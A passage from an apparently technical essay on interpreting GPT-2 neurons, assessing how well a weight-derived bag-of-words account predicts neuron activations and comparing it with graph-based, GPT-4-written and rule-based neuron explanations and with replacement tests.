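Gibson also ran the comparison on 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText for all the selected neurons. The median correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.9485, and the median FVU was 0.1426. The square root of that FVU is about 0.38, so for a neuron with the median FVU, predictions are typically off by about 0.38 times the standard deviation of its contextual contribution across texts.

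Gibson concludes that the account should be reliable for finding a neuron's qualitative role, and the figures support this modest claim. They don't measure how well the account predicts the neuron's activation on unaltered text, because they leave out the rest of the pre-activation and the effect of GELU, and because the current token in ordinary text usually isn't " the".

The score for the whole pre-activation could be better or worse than 0.14. Suppose the contextual contribution and the rest of the pre-activation vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one knew the rest exactly, the squared error would stay at 0.14 while the variance doubled, so the FVU would fall to 0.07. But if using the " the" table at other tokens also added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared error would rise to 0.39 and the FVU to about 0.20. Converting the paper's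 figures into a score for the whole neuron would require measuring the missing parts.

The medians also give little information about the weaker neurons. They cover only the neurons that passed the selection test, a small fraction of the layer's 3,072, and half of those have a correlation below 0.9485. The paper doesn't report how far below, only that the correlations are consistently strong and positive.

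Good overall scores can also hide large errors on texts about a neuron's subject, because most web pages are about something else. Imagine an astronomy neuron whose true contribution is near 0 in 980 texts and near 3 in the 20 texts about astronomy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. If the account were exactly right on the 980 and too low by 1 on the 20, it would miss about a third of the neuron's response to every astronomy text. Yet the correlation would be 0.98 and the FVU 0.075, both better than Gibson's medians. The plots for texts on a neuron's own subject are therefore important evidence, even though there are only four.

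### Why the FVU is higher than the correlation suggests

If the predictions' only fault were random scatter, a correlation of 0.9485 would give an FVU of about 1 − 0.9485², or 0.10. The median FVU is higher, at 0.14, because two kinds of error raise the FVU as usually defined but don't affect the correlation. One is a constant offset, as in the earlier example where every prediction was 1 too high. The other is a wrong scale, where the predictions vary too much or too little.

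The exact relation is

FVU = (1 − r²) + (k − r)² + b²,

where r is the correlation, k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and b is the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations of the true values. The first term is the scatter that would remain if one corrected the predictions with the best-fitting straight line. The second comes from the wrong scale and the third from the offset. (The second term is zero when k equals r, not 1, because an imperfect set of predictions has the smallest squared error when it varies slightly less than the truth.)

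With r at 0.9485, scatter contributes 0.100 to the FVU, leaving 0.042 to be explained. If the predictions vary by the right amount, an offset of 0.20 standard deviations would produce this remainder. With no offset, the predictions would have to vary about 15 per cent too much or 26 per cent too little. None of these errors is huge, but each would shift the point at which the explanation predicts firing.

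Gibson doesn't give a formula for the FVU, but it can't be one that first corrects the predictions' offset and scale. With such a formula, every neuron's FVU would be exactly 1 − r², which falls as r rises, so the neuron with the median correlation would also have the median FVU. That median would be 0.100, which differs from the reported one. On the usual definition, the predictions for at least some neurons must therefore have an offset or the wrong scale.

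The size of the offset and scale errors is less clear, because the median FVU and the median scatter may come from different neurons. Suppose three neurons have scatter terms of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and only the first has offset or scale error, which adds 0.10. Their FVUs are then 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. The median FVU is 0.15 and the median scatter is 0.10, but the neuron with the median scatter has no offset or scale error.

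Gibson notes that the plots also sometimes show a small systematic bias, for which the paper has no explanation.

### The Bible, program code and the start of a text

Gibson attributes the error for neuron 1710 on the Bible to the text's abnormal density of stop words, which affects the denominators of some heads. This is a likely explanation, because the account underestimates a head's contribution when the head's true denominator is smaller than the one from the calibration text.

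In the earlier work, Gibson found that the Bible's denominator is below average in head 6, which gives more weight to keywords, and above average in head 8, which gives more weight to stop words. Gibson attributed this to the many line breaks between verses. The account should therefore underestimate head 6's contribution and overestimate head 8's. If a religion neuron gets most of its evidence from keywords, head 6 may well matter more to it.

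For example, suppose the account predicts a contribution of 2.0 through head 6 and 0.5 through head 8, or 2.5 in total. If the true denominator is 20 per cent lower in head 6 and 25 per cent higher in head 8, the true contributions are 2.5 and 0.4, or 2.9 in total, so the prediction is 0.4 too low. On the same text, the prediction could be too high for a neuron that depends mainly on head 8.

Because the denominators are fairly stable within a text, such an error roughly multiplies every prediction by the same number. If all the predictions for one text are 20 per cent too low, their correlation with the true values is still 1. If the true values average one standard deviation above zero, the error adds 0.08 to the FVU, half from the wrong scale and half from the offset in the mean. Across many texts the multiplier varies, so the errors also produce scatter and the correlation falls.

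Code presents a similar problem, because programs also have unusual denominators. Neuron 1498, whose top tokens include "import", "struct", "Java" and "Python", responds to code. The paper doesn't say whether the predicted response is too high or too low there. The unusual denominators alone don't determine which, since the error also depends on how much each head contributes to the neuron.

This suggests that the account should work better for neurons that respond to a subject than for those that respond to a form of text. An article about Jupiter contains "the" and "of" about as often as an article about taxes, but a program or a book of scripture doesn't. The calibration text is therefore a poor guide for neurons that respond to those forms. This problem would rarely appear in random web pages, because few of them are programs or scripture.

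Predictions may also be less accurate near the start of a text. According to the post *positional kernels of attention heads*, the denominators of many heads fall as the text goes on, whatever the text is about. Gibson earlier attributed this to the special token at the start of the text, which has a large content factor and draws much of the attention for the first 50 to 100 tokens. An explanation that used mid-text denominators near the start would divide by too little and overestimate the contribution of the words.

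The paper's plots of denominator stability don't show this trend because Gibson divides each denominator by its average at the same position over 1,000 texts, which removes any change across positions that the texts share. This is a reasonable way to test whether denominators differ between texts, but it doesn't show that one set of denominators works for every position.

Calibrating by domain, as Gibson suggests, could reduce the errors on unusual texts. Calibrating on scripture, for instance, should remove much of the underestimate on the Bible. Grouping texts by their denominators might also raise the correlation over a mixed collection, because fewer texts would have the wrong multiplier. But new denominators can't correct errors from the shared kernel or the split keys, and a tutorial that alternates between prose and code has no single right calibration. The paper doesn't report the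 accuracy of recalibrated accounts, so it is unknown how much of the error recalibration would remove.

### How often the account would get firing wrong

Gibson's claim about decision boundaries would be easy to test by choosing a threshold for each neuron, running many texts through the model, and reporting precision and recall. Neither check does this. Simple calculations can still show when the claim would hold, but they assume convenient distributions, so they are illustrations rather than measurements.

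If we treat the error of about 0.5 from the first check as the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the chance that the account puts a point on the wrong side of the threshold depends on how far the true value is from the threshold. If 0.5 was closer to the largest error in the plot, the account would make this mistake less often than our assumption implies.

| Distance from threshold | Chance of a wrong decision |
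|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% |

The same explanation could therefore be almost always right, or be wrong a third of the time, depending on how many true values lie close to the threshold.

For the paper's plots, Gibson chose one text that should activate the neuron and one that should not. Such a pair tends to put most points far from any sensible threshold, where even a fairly inaccurate explanation correctly predicts which side of the threshold they fall on. A British newspaper's report on American football, or a novel in which a character owns a telescope, would be a harder test.

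An offset makes one kind of error more common than the other. If the account's predictions are 0.4 too low on average, with the same scatter of 0.5, it misses 42 per cent of the firings that are 0.5 above the threshold but wrongly predicts firing for only 4 per cent of the points that are 0.5 below it. Without the offset, both figures would be 16 per cent. On the Bible, the account of neuron 1710 should therefore miss real firings much more often than it predicts false ones. Lowering the account's threshold by 0.4 would remove the imbalance, but that requires knowing the offset.

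Suppose the predicted and true contributions are jointly normal, with the correlation of 0.9485 from the second check, and the account's threshold is set so that it predicts firing exactly as often as the neuron fires. How well the account predicts firing then depends on how rare firing is.

| How often the neuron fires | Account agrees with neuron | Agreement if one always predicted "no firing" | Real firings missed |
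|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 90% | 22% |
| 2% | 98.8% | 98% | 31% |

As firing becomes rarer, the account agrees with the neuron on more texts, but only because most texts become easy cases. It also misses a larger share of the firings. In the last row, the neuron fires on 20 of 1,000 texts. The account correctly predicts 14 of these firings, misses 6, and wrongly predicts firing on 6 other texts. It therefore agrees with the neuron on 988 texts, compared with 980 for never predicting firing.

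An offset of 0.20 standard deviations would be enough to explain the gap between the two medians. If the predictions are too low by that amount and the threshold is unchanged, the account predicts firing on only 12 texts, 10 of them correctly. It then misses half of the real firings, compared with less than a third without the offset. Agreement is still 98.8 per cent because the account also predicts fewer false firings.

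Real neurons are unlikely to follow a normal distribution this closely. A neuron that responds to a narrow subject may have low values on nearly all texts and very high values on a few, with little in between. The explanation would then find more of the firings than the last row suggests. The values of a neuron that responds to a writing style may vary more smoothly, with many texts near the threshold.

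### Right about firing, wrong about values, and the reverse

An account can correctly predict when a neuron fires and still predict its values poorly, as with the imagined astronomy neuron. The true contribution is near 3 on astronomy texts and near 0 elsewhere, and the account predicts about 2 for the astronomy texts. With the threshold at 1, the account is right about firing for nearly every text, even though it underestimates the response to astronomy texts by about a third. The threshold lies in a wide gap between the two groups of texts, and the error is too small to move a prediction across the threshold. Such an account is good enough for finding out what a neuron detects, but not for working out how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the network, unless later layers are insensitive to the error.

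Gibson's results for neuron 508 may well be an example of this. Astronomy texts contain many words that other texts lack, and their stop words are normal. A wrong scale would do little harm to the decision there, and moving the threshold could correct for it.

The reverse happens when most of the true values are close to the threshold. Suppose 900 of 1,000 values are 0.05 from the threshold, on either side, the other 100 are 3 from it, and the account's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The 100 distant values make the variance large, so the FVU is about 0.01 and the correlation 0.99, far better than anything Gibson reports. But the account mispredicts whether the neuron fires for 31 per cent of the 900 close values, or 28 per cent of all 1,000.

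Most of these wrong decisions would hardly affect the network. If the threshold is a pre-activation of zero, GELU turns 0.05 into 0.026 and −0.05 into −0.024, so the neuron's output is nearly the same on either side. The error is serious only for someone who needs a yes-or-no answer, such as a researcher using the neuron to sort texts. This could be a problem with neuron 300, because many pages of English contain few spellings or names that distinguish British from American writing. On those pages, even a small error in the predicted value could change the answer.

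## Token tables, rules and labels checked against recorded activations

Gibson derived the token weights from the network's parameters and used recordings only to check them. Most other accounts of neurons start from the recordings. A researcher runs the model on a lot of text, notes where a neuron responds, fits a table, a set of rules or a verbal label to those places, and tests the result on more recordings. Unlike Gibson's derivation, this works in any layer of any model. However, an explanation's score depends heavily on which texts were used to fit it and which were used to test it. The main studies date from 2023 and used models that were small or old even then, so their numbers are out of date, but the problems they ran into remain.

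### Tables and graphs built from a neuron's top examples

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of look-up table with their own, more elaborate explanations of neurons. They used a research model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once. More of the model's neurons therefore have a single meaning, which should make it easier to describe than GPT-2. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages of training data that activated it most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long. They built the explanations from ten of these, picked at random, and tested them on the other ten.

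Their token look-up table stores the highest activation recorded for each token and predicts zero for tokens not in the table. Storing the highest value instead of the average greatly changes the predictions. For the earlier neuron that responds to "return" only in Go code, a table of averages stores 0.2 and, with a threshold of 1, never predicts firing. A table of maxima stores 2 and predicts firing on every "return", so it finds every real firing, but only one in ten of its firing predictions is correct.

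The second table stores each token with the five tokens before it. It predicts firing only when all six match, so it rarely predicts firing but is usually right when it does.

Neuron to Graph, the method after which the paper is named, looks for the context a neuron actually needs. One neuron in the paper responds to "except" when one of several other tokens comes before it. Suppose a passage contains "they had invited everyone in town except", and the neuron responds most strongly on the last word. The program processes it in four steps:

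1. It starts with "except" alone and adds the preceding tokens back, from right to left, until the activation reaches half its original value. Suppose this leaves "everyone in town except".
2. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token and measures how much the activation on "except" falls. Here "everyone" turns out to matter, and "in" and "town" do not. (The paper's formula for this has its fraction upside down, but the text makes the intention clear.)
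3. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, proposes substitutes for the important token, such as "everybody". The program keeps those that preserve at least half of the activation.
4. It stores each surviving sequence as a path: "everyone", any token, any token, "except". Paths with the same ending share a branch, which produces the graph.

To predict an activation, the program looks up the current token and follows the preceding tokens back along the branches. If the tokens complete a path, it predicts the activation stored there, or the highest one if several paths match. Otherwise it predicts zero.

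The graph is therefore a list of alternative patterns, each of which either matches or doesn't. This suits a neuron that responds to "social security" much better than one that responds to British English. If twenty British words each contribute a little, removing any one of them hardly lowers the activation, so the program would mark nearly all of them as unimportant. Each gap in a path also has a fixed length, because each "any token" matches exactly one token. The path above wouldn't match "everyone in the town except" unless another example supplied a path with a longer gap. A weighted sum has neither problem, but it can't require that two particular words occur together.

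For the test, Foote and colleagues divided each activation by the neuron's maximum in the training data and counted anything above 0.5 as firing. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, averaged over the neurons in a layer.

| Layer | Token table | Five-token table | Neuron to Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.84 / 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.36 / 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.82 / 0.65 |
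| 3 | 0.29 / 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.75 / 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.23 / 0.82 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.22 / 0.78 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.66 / 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.20 / 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.37 |

The paper describes these statistics as covering only the tokens on which the neuron fired. Taken literally, that would make every precision 1, because a false positive can occur only on a token where the neuron did not fire. The researchers presumably mean that they scored predictions of firing and gave no credit for correctly predicting that the neuron would not fire.

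In the first layer, a table that ignores context predicts 89 per cent of the firings, but more than half of its predictions are false. Adding the context patterns removes many of the false predictions and few correct ones. By the sixth layer, even the graph has an average precision of only 0.38. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract things, which many different tokens can express. They also removed the preceding tokens a few at a time for 100 neurons in each layer, and found that activation in the later layers depended on tokens further back. One neuron in the fifth layer depended on "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", which ends the scientific names of animal families and could occur at varying distances.

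These scores probably overstate the graph's precision on ordinary text, because the test passages are also among the neuron's top 20. Suppose the neuron fires on 10 of every 1,000 tokens in these passages but only 1 of every 1,000 elsewhere. At the first layer's average recall and precision, the graph finds 8.4 of the 10 firings and makes about 4 false predictions. If it made false predictions at the same rate on ordinary text, its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.17. Ordinary text may contain fewer of the near misses that cause false predictions, but with half as many false predictions, precision would still be only 0.29.

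### Labels written by GPT-4

A table for a whole vocabulary is long, and a graph can be too, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried short phrases instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 received passages with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a phrase such as "days of the week". In a separate step, called simulation, GPT-4 received only the phrase and some text, and guessed the activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

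According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and based each label on the 20 with the strongest responses. A neuron fires so rarely that a random sample of text might contain hardly any firings to score, so the researchers reported scores on a mixture of top and random passages as well as on random text alone.

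Correlation is a natural choice here because a label like "days of the week" doesn't specify whether the activation on "Wednesday" should be 0.5 or 5. Even a perfect correlation is therefore no evidence that a label predicts a neuron's activation values.

Most labels scored badly. OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, and scores were lower for larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Low scores may partly reflect the neurons themselves, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions, which are weighted combinations of its neurons, that were easy to label. According to Atkinson and Feucht,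 the directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the search kept adjusting each direction to raise its score.

Bills and colleagues, who credit these experiments to Dan Mossing, also compared their labels with token tables. One table stored each token's average activation, whereas Foote and colleagues used maxima. Another used only the weights. According to the notes to OpenAI's code, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, each of its values is the token's embedding multiplied by the learnt scale of the LayerNorm before the neurons, then by the neuron's input weights. The result is what the current token contributes directly to the neuron. It leaves out everything that arrives from earlier tokens through attention, the part that Gibson's token contributions describe.

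If a label predicts a neuron's activations better than a table of single tokens does, the neuron probably depends on context. By comparing neurons with token baselines, Mossing found many worth a closer look, including some that respond to similes.

The recorded activations used in these checks were slightly wrong. In August 2023, OpenAI found that it had run the GPT-2 models with a faster substitute for their original GELU function. In GPT-2 Small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one in a thousand activations was off by more than 0.17. These errors are trivial for an activation of 3, but they matter in studies of weak responses. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so the largest errors are as big as a neuron's entire negative range.

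### Whether a neuron fires on everything its label names, and on nothing else

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6 per cent). They treated each label as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string the label covers and on no others.

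The researchers tested each half of the claim with separate sentences. To find strings that the label covers but the neuron ignores, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, then put each one into a sentence. To find strings that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

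The labels had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not fire on about a third of the test strings that matched their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the strings on which the neurons fired. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. A neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years responded to "1959" but not to "2003", and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

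A token table could have recorded the difference between "Wednesday" and "Thursday", but the label names only the category. DeepSeek-R1's label for neuron 704, "UK Culture and Governance", also omits the American half of the table. Labels can also be too vague to test. More than 30 per cent of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the words "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. A table of token weights is less pleasant to read than a phrase, but it has only one interpretation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium than natural language.

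The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so an activation of 0.01 on an unrelated word counts against the label as much as an activation of 3. Raising the threshold would probably improve recall, if the firings that the label misses are mostly weak. But it would lower precision, because the neuron would fire on even fewer of the strings that the label names. Precision and recall also depend on the mix of test sentences. A rare colour word counts as much as a common one, so they don't measure error rates on ordinary text.

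A label can correlate at 0.8 with a neuron and still do this badly because, as Huang and colleagues point out, OpenAI's score used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If GPT-4 predicts that the neuron fires on both, the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the passages. If 1 per cent of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. This calculation leaves out the five top passages, which are about the year 2000 and may well mention 2001. The estimate is more accurate for a label whose wrong half is unrelated to the right half.

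Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. The score may still be informative over its full range, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to be weak when one of the quantities hardly varies.

Several neurons with similar labels may together indicate a concept that no single neuron tracks exactly. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a probe on a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

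| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons from a layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The labels help to find one or two relevant neurons. With 16 neurons, a random selection works nearly as well, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from fitting a weighted sum to the concept rather than from the labels.

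These results are about labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. According to Atkinson and Feucht, labels improved slowly as the model that wrote them got larger, and today's models would probably write better ones from the same evidence. However, even a better model can't infer what the neuron does on "2001" from passages about the year 2000 if none of them contains "2001".

### Whether the labelled neurons affect the output

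Bills and colleagues had a second score, based on a replacement test with the simulated activations, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It measures how far the model's predictions move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then compares this with the movement caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation).

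If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 and the average changes it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. Dividing by the second change keeps neurons with no effect on the output from passing the replacement test too easily, since their numerator and denominator are both small. It also makes the score unstable for these neurons, because a tiny difference between two tiny numbers can change it a lot. Calculating the score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

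Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a neuron's activation changes the model's output as the explanation predicts. Suppose an explanation says that a neuron represents years. The model correctly continues the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and puts that value into the run on 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers call this an interchange intervention and report the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

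They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 (27 per cent) of OpenAI's labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well the relevant label scored and swapped the top 1 per cent, then larger shares, up to all of them. They compared this with swapping randomly chosen neurons, and with ranking neurons by how selectively they responded to words for the concept in the test prompts.

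Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the labels did better than chance but still far worse than ranking by recorded activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

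The last result is only weak evidence against any one label. If hundreds of neurons jointly encode a number, swapping one should do almost nothing, even if its label is perfect. The failure of the label-based ranking is harder to excuse, because the activation-based ranking worked with the same number of neurons, though it had the unfair advantage of using activations from the test prompts themselves. Still, someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or locations would have gained little or nothing from the labels.

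### Rules in which one token suppresses a response

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced labels with explicit rules. Their work is the closest to Gibson's because it also uses GPT-2 Small and builds its descriptions from the attention weights, but it describes features instead of neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head, using 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText in sequences of 64. For the heads' inputs, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. In the first layer, most of these input features are easy to match to tokens.

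The basic rule is a skip-gram, a pair of tokens with any number of others in between. For example, one first-layer feature activates on "then" when "If" occurred earlier. Two scores computed from the weights support such a rule. The attention score measures how strongly "then" attends to "If", and the value score measures how much "If" raises the feature's activation once it receives attention. If both are positive, the pair becomes a candidate. A feature's explanation is a list of such pairs, and it predicts that the feature will fire whenever any one of them occurs.

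Such a list differs from a bag-of-words account in two ways. It specifies both the current token and the earlier one, whereas Gibson fixes the current token as " the". It also doesn't add up evidence, so ten weak pairs count for no more than one.

Each feature has far too many possible pairs to list, so Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how sensitive the output was to each pair on a small amount of training text. With the second ranking, fewer rules captured more of the real firings, but they also made more false predictions. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower F1 scores.

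The test was fairly easy. It required predicting only whether the feature was active, and it paired the highest-activating sequences with random ones in which the feature was inactive. As the researchers acknowledge, this favours recall over precision, because random text rarely contains near misses. A list that never predicted firing also received a precision of 1, which inflates the precision of short lists.

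The paper's "absence rules" are of most interest for bag-of-words accounts. One feature responds to "com" after "://", which usually marks the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" also occurs. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" subtracts almost nothing directly. It suppresses the feature by taking attention away from "://". The attention score from "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://".

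A table of token contributions can represent "color" pulling neuron 704 down, but it has no entry for the effect of "twitter", which changes what another token contributes. This change happens through the softmax denominator, which Gibson holds fixed. The feature belongs to head 0 of the first layer, one of the six contextual heads that Gibson's account covers.

The damage from this depends on how widely the head spreads its attention. Suppose 50 tokens have equal kernel weights, "://" has a content factor of 10, and the others have a factor of 1. "://" then receives 10/59 of the attention, or 17 per cent. If "twitter", with a factor of 12, replaces one of the ordinary tokens, the share of "://" falls to 10/70, or 14 per cent. If the head attended only to "://" and "twitter", the share of "://" would be 45 per cent, down from 100 per cent without "twitter". Gibson's approximation is adequate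 in the first case but not the second. Because contextual heads average widely, most of their absence rules should be closer to the first case, although "com" may concentrate a head's attention much more than " the" does.

Friedman and colleagues found possible absence rules for a majority of features across the model. For the first layer, the paper gives the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. A feature counted if at least one input feature had a negative value score and drew more attention than the feature's best pair. The count therefore shows how many features could be suppressed, but suppression is less common in real text. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples containing a feature's best pair also contained the suppressing token, and activations were lower on those examples.

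To check that the token caused the drop, the researchers added it to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. The activation fell further with each copy, up to four. Some of this fall may not be specific to the token, since any extra word takes some attention from the others. Adding neutral words to the same texts would show how much of the fall comes from this effect.

The paper also gives a few examples of counting rules, in which a feature responds more strongly the more often a word occurs. One feature in head 10, another of the contextual heads, tends to have a higher activation when "games" occurs several times. This is close to what a bag-of-words account describes. An average can act as a count if some token, such as the special token at the start of a text, absorbs the attention that the others don't take. If that token has a content factor of 10, each "games" has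 1, and the rest have almost none, then one, two and three occurrences receive 9, 17 and 23 per cent of the attention in total. The response rises with every occurrence, but by less each time.

### What the example texts leave out

Even a test on fresh passages can't reveal a neuron's response to kinds of text that their source doesn't contain. Foote and colleagues cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) for the warning that a neuron whose strongest responses in one dataset share a clear pattern may respond to something different in another. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of ingredients and to lists of chemical reagents. Someone with only recipes would label it "cooking" and get an excellent score when testing the label on more recipes, while someone with only chemistry papers would do equally well with a different label.

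Splitting the examples into two halves doesn't help, because both halves come from the same collection. The split can also put every example of a behaviour in the test half. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responded to a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". If only two of a neuron's 20 passages show one of its behaviours, the chance that both end up in the test half is 10/20 × 9/19, or 24 per cent. The account would then be built from examples that lack that behaviour. The test would at least count this omission against the account, but it can't do so for a behaviour missing from all 20 passages.

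Rare tokens are the extreme case. *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that seemed to respond to a single token but also responded to an unrelated Hindi character. A sample of mostly English text could easily miss this. Friedman and colleagues looked for examples in 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If a character occurs once in every 10 million tokens, such a sample has a 73 per cent chance of not containing it. Even if the character appears once in the sample, a ranking of the strongest responses may leave it out.

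The omission barely affects predictions of the neuron's activation on English web pages, where the character almost never occurs. It matters a great deal for Hindi text, where the character may occur in every sentence, and for any claim that the neuron responds to only one thing.

An account derived from weights, such as Gibson's, avoids this blind spot because it covers even the rarest tokens. ROTATE, a method from April 2026, also derives lists of tokens from a neuron's weights without running the model. But such a list can rank a token highly even if it never occurs in practice, or never occurs in a context where the neuron would fire. Only recordings can show which listed tokens actually drive the neuron.

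## Putting a simplified part in place of the real one

Correlation and the FVU treat an error of 0.5 in a neuron's predicted value the same wherever it occurs, but that error may greatly change the model's next-token prediction at one position and barely affect it at another. A replacement test measures these effects by substituting the explanation's prediction for the neuron's real value and running the rest of the model.

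### Running the test on one neuron

For a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, the test would go like this:

1. Run the model on a text and record the loss at every position.
2. Run it again. At each position, subtract the true contextual contribution from the neuron's pre-activation and add the contribution that the account predicts.
3. Apply GELU and pass the result on in place of the neuron's real activation.
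4. Let the later layers run as usual and record the loss again.
5. Repeat the run with the neuron fixed at its average activation, as a yardstick.

Gibson's work doesn't include such a test, and nobody else seems to have published one for this account. It would be more demanding than Gibson's second check because it would run on unaltered text.

For a small error, the change in loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ · h · δ²,

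where δ is the error in the activation, g is how steeply the loss rises with the activation at that position, and h is how quickly that slope changes. The usual unit of loss is the nat. One extra nat means that the model gave the correct next token a probability 2.7 times lower. With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.5 changes the loss by about 0.1 nats. With a slope of 0.002, it changes the loss by only 0.001, but both errors add the same amount to the FVU.

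The slope is positive at some positions and negative at others, so if the account's errors are unrelated to the slope, the first term largely cancels over a long text. The second term remains and grows with the square of the error, so halving every error cuts the average damage to a quarter. Because of the cancellation, the average loss can also miss large changes in the model's predictions. If a replacement raises the loss by 0.5 nats at half the positions and lowers it by 0.5 nats at the others, the average stays the same even though every prediction has changed. Comparing the two output distributions at each position, as Bills and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

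Neurons also differ greatly in how much they matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". They let about 200 neurons vary, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The preference stayed almost as strong as in the full model, which has over 450,000 neurons. For this task, explanations of nearly every neuron could be useless without doing any harm, but a modest error in explaining one of the 200 might matter. A different task would probably depend on different neurons.

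The measure used in the last step also affects the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes tests that keep only a circuit, a small set of components thought to produce a certain prediction, and replace the outputs of all other components. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the researchers used zeros as replacements, but in only 3 per cent when they used outputs from a different input. Zeros preserved the prediction more often because they also removed the effect of components outside the circuit that had been lowering the predicted token's score.

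A GELU neuron's usual activation may be well away from zero, so its average activation is a fairer baseline than zero. Its activations on an unrelated text are another useful baseline, because they have a realistic spread but occur at the wrong positions. An explanation whose predicted activations do no better than these has captured little that matters about the context.

### Whether later heads average the errors away

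Gibson recognised that errors of about 0.5 at individual positions may not matter, depending on how later layers use the neuron. If a later attention head averages the neuron's output over many positions, the errors shrink and the bag-of-words explanation could be a good substitute. But if later layers make significant use of the exact activations, explaining the model would require a much more accurate substitute.

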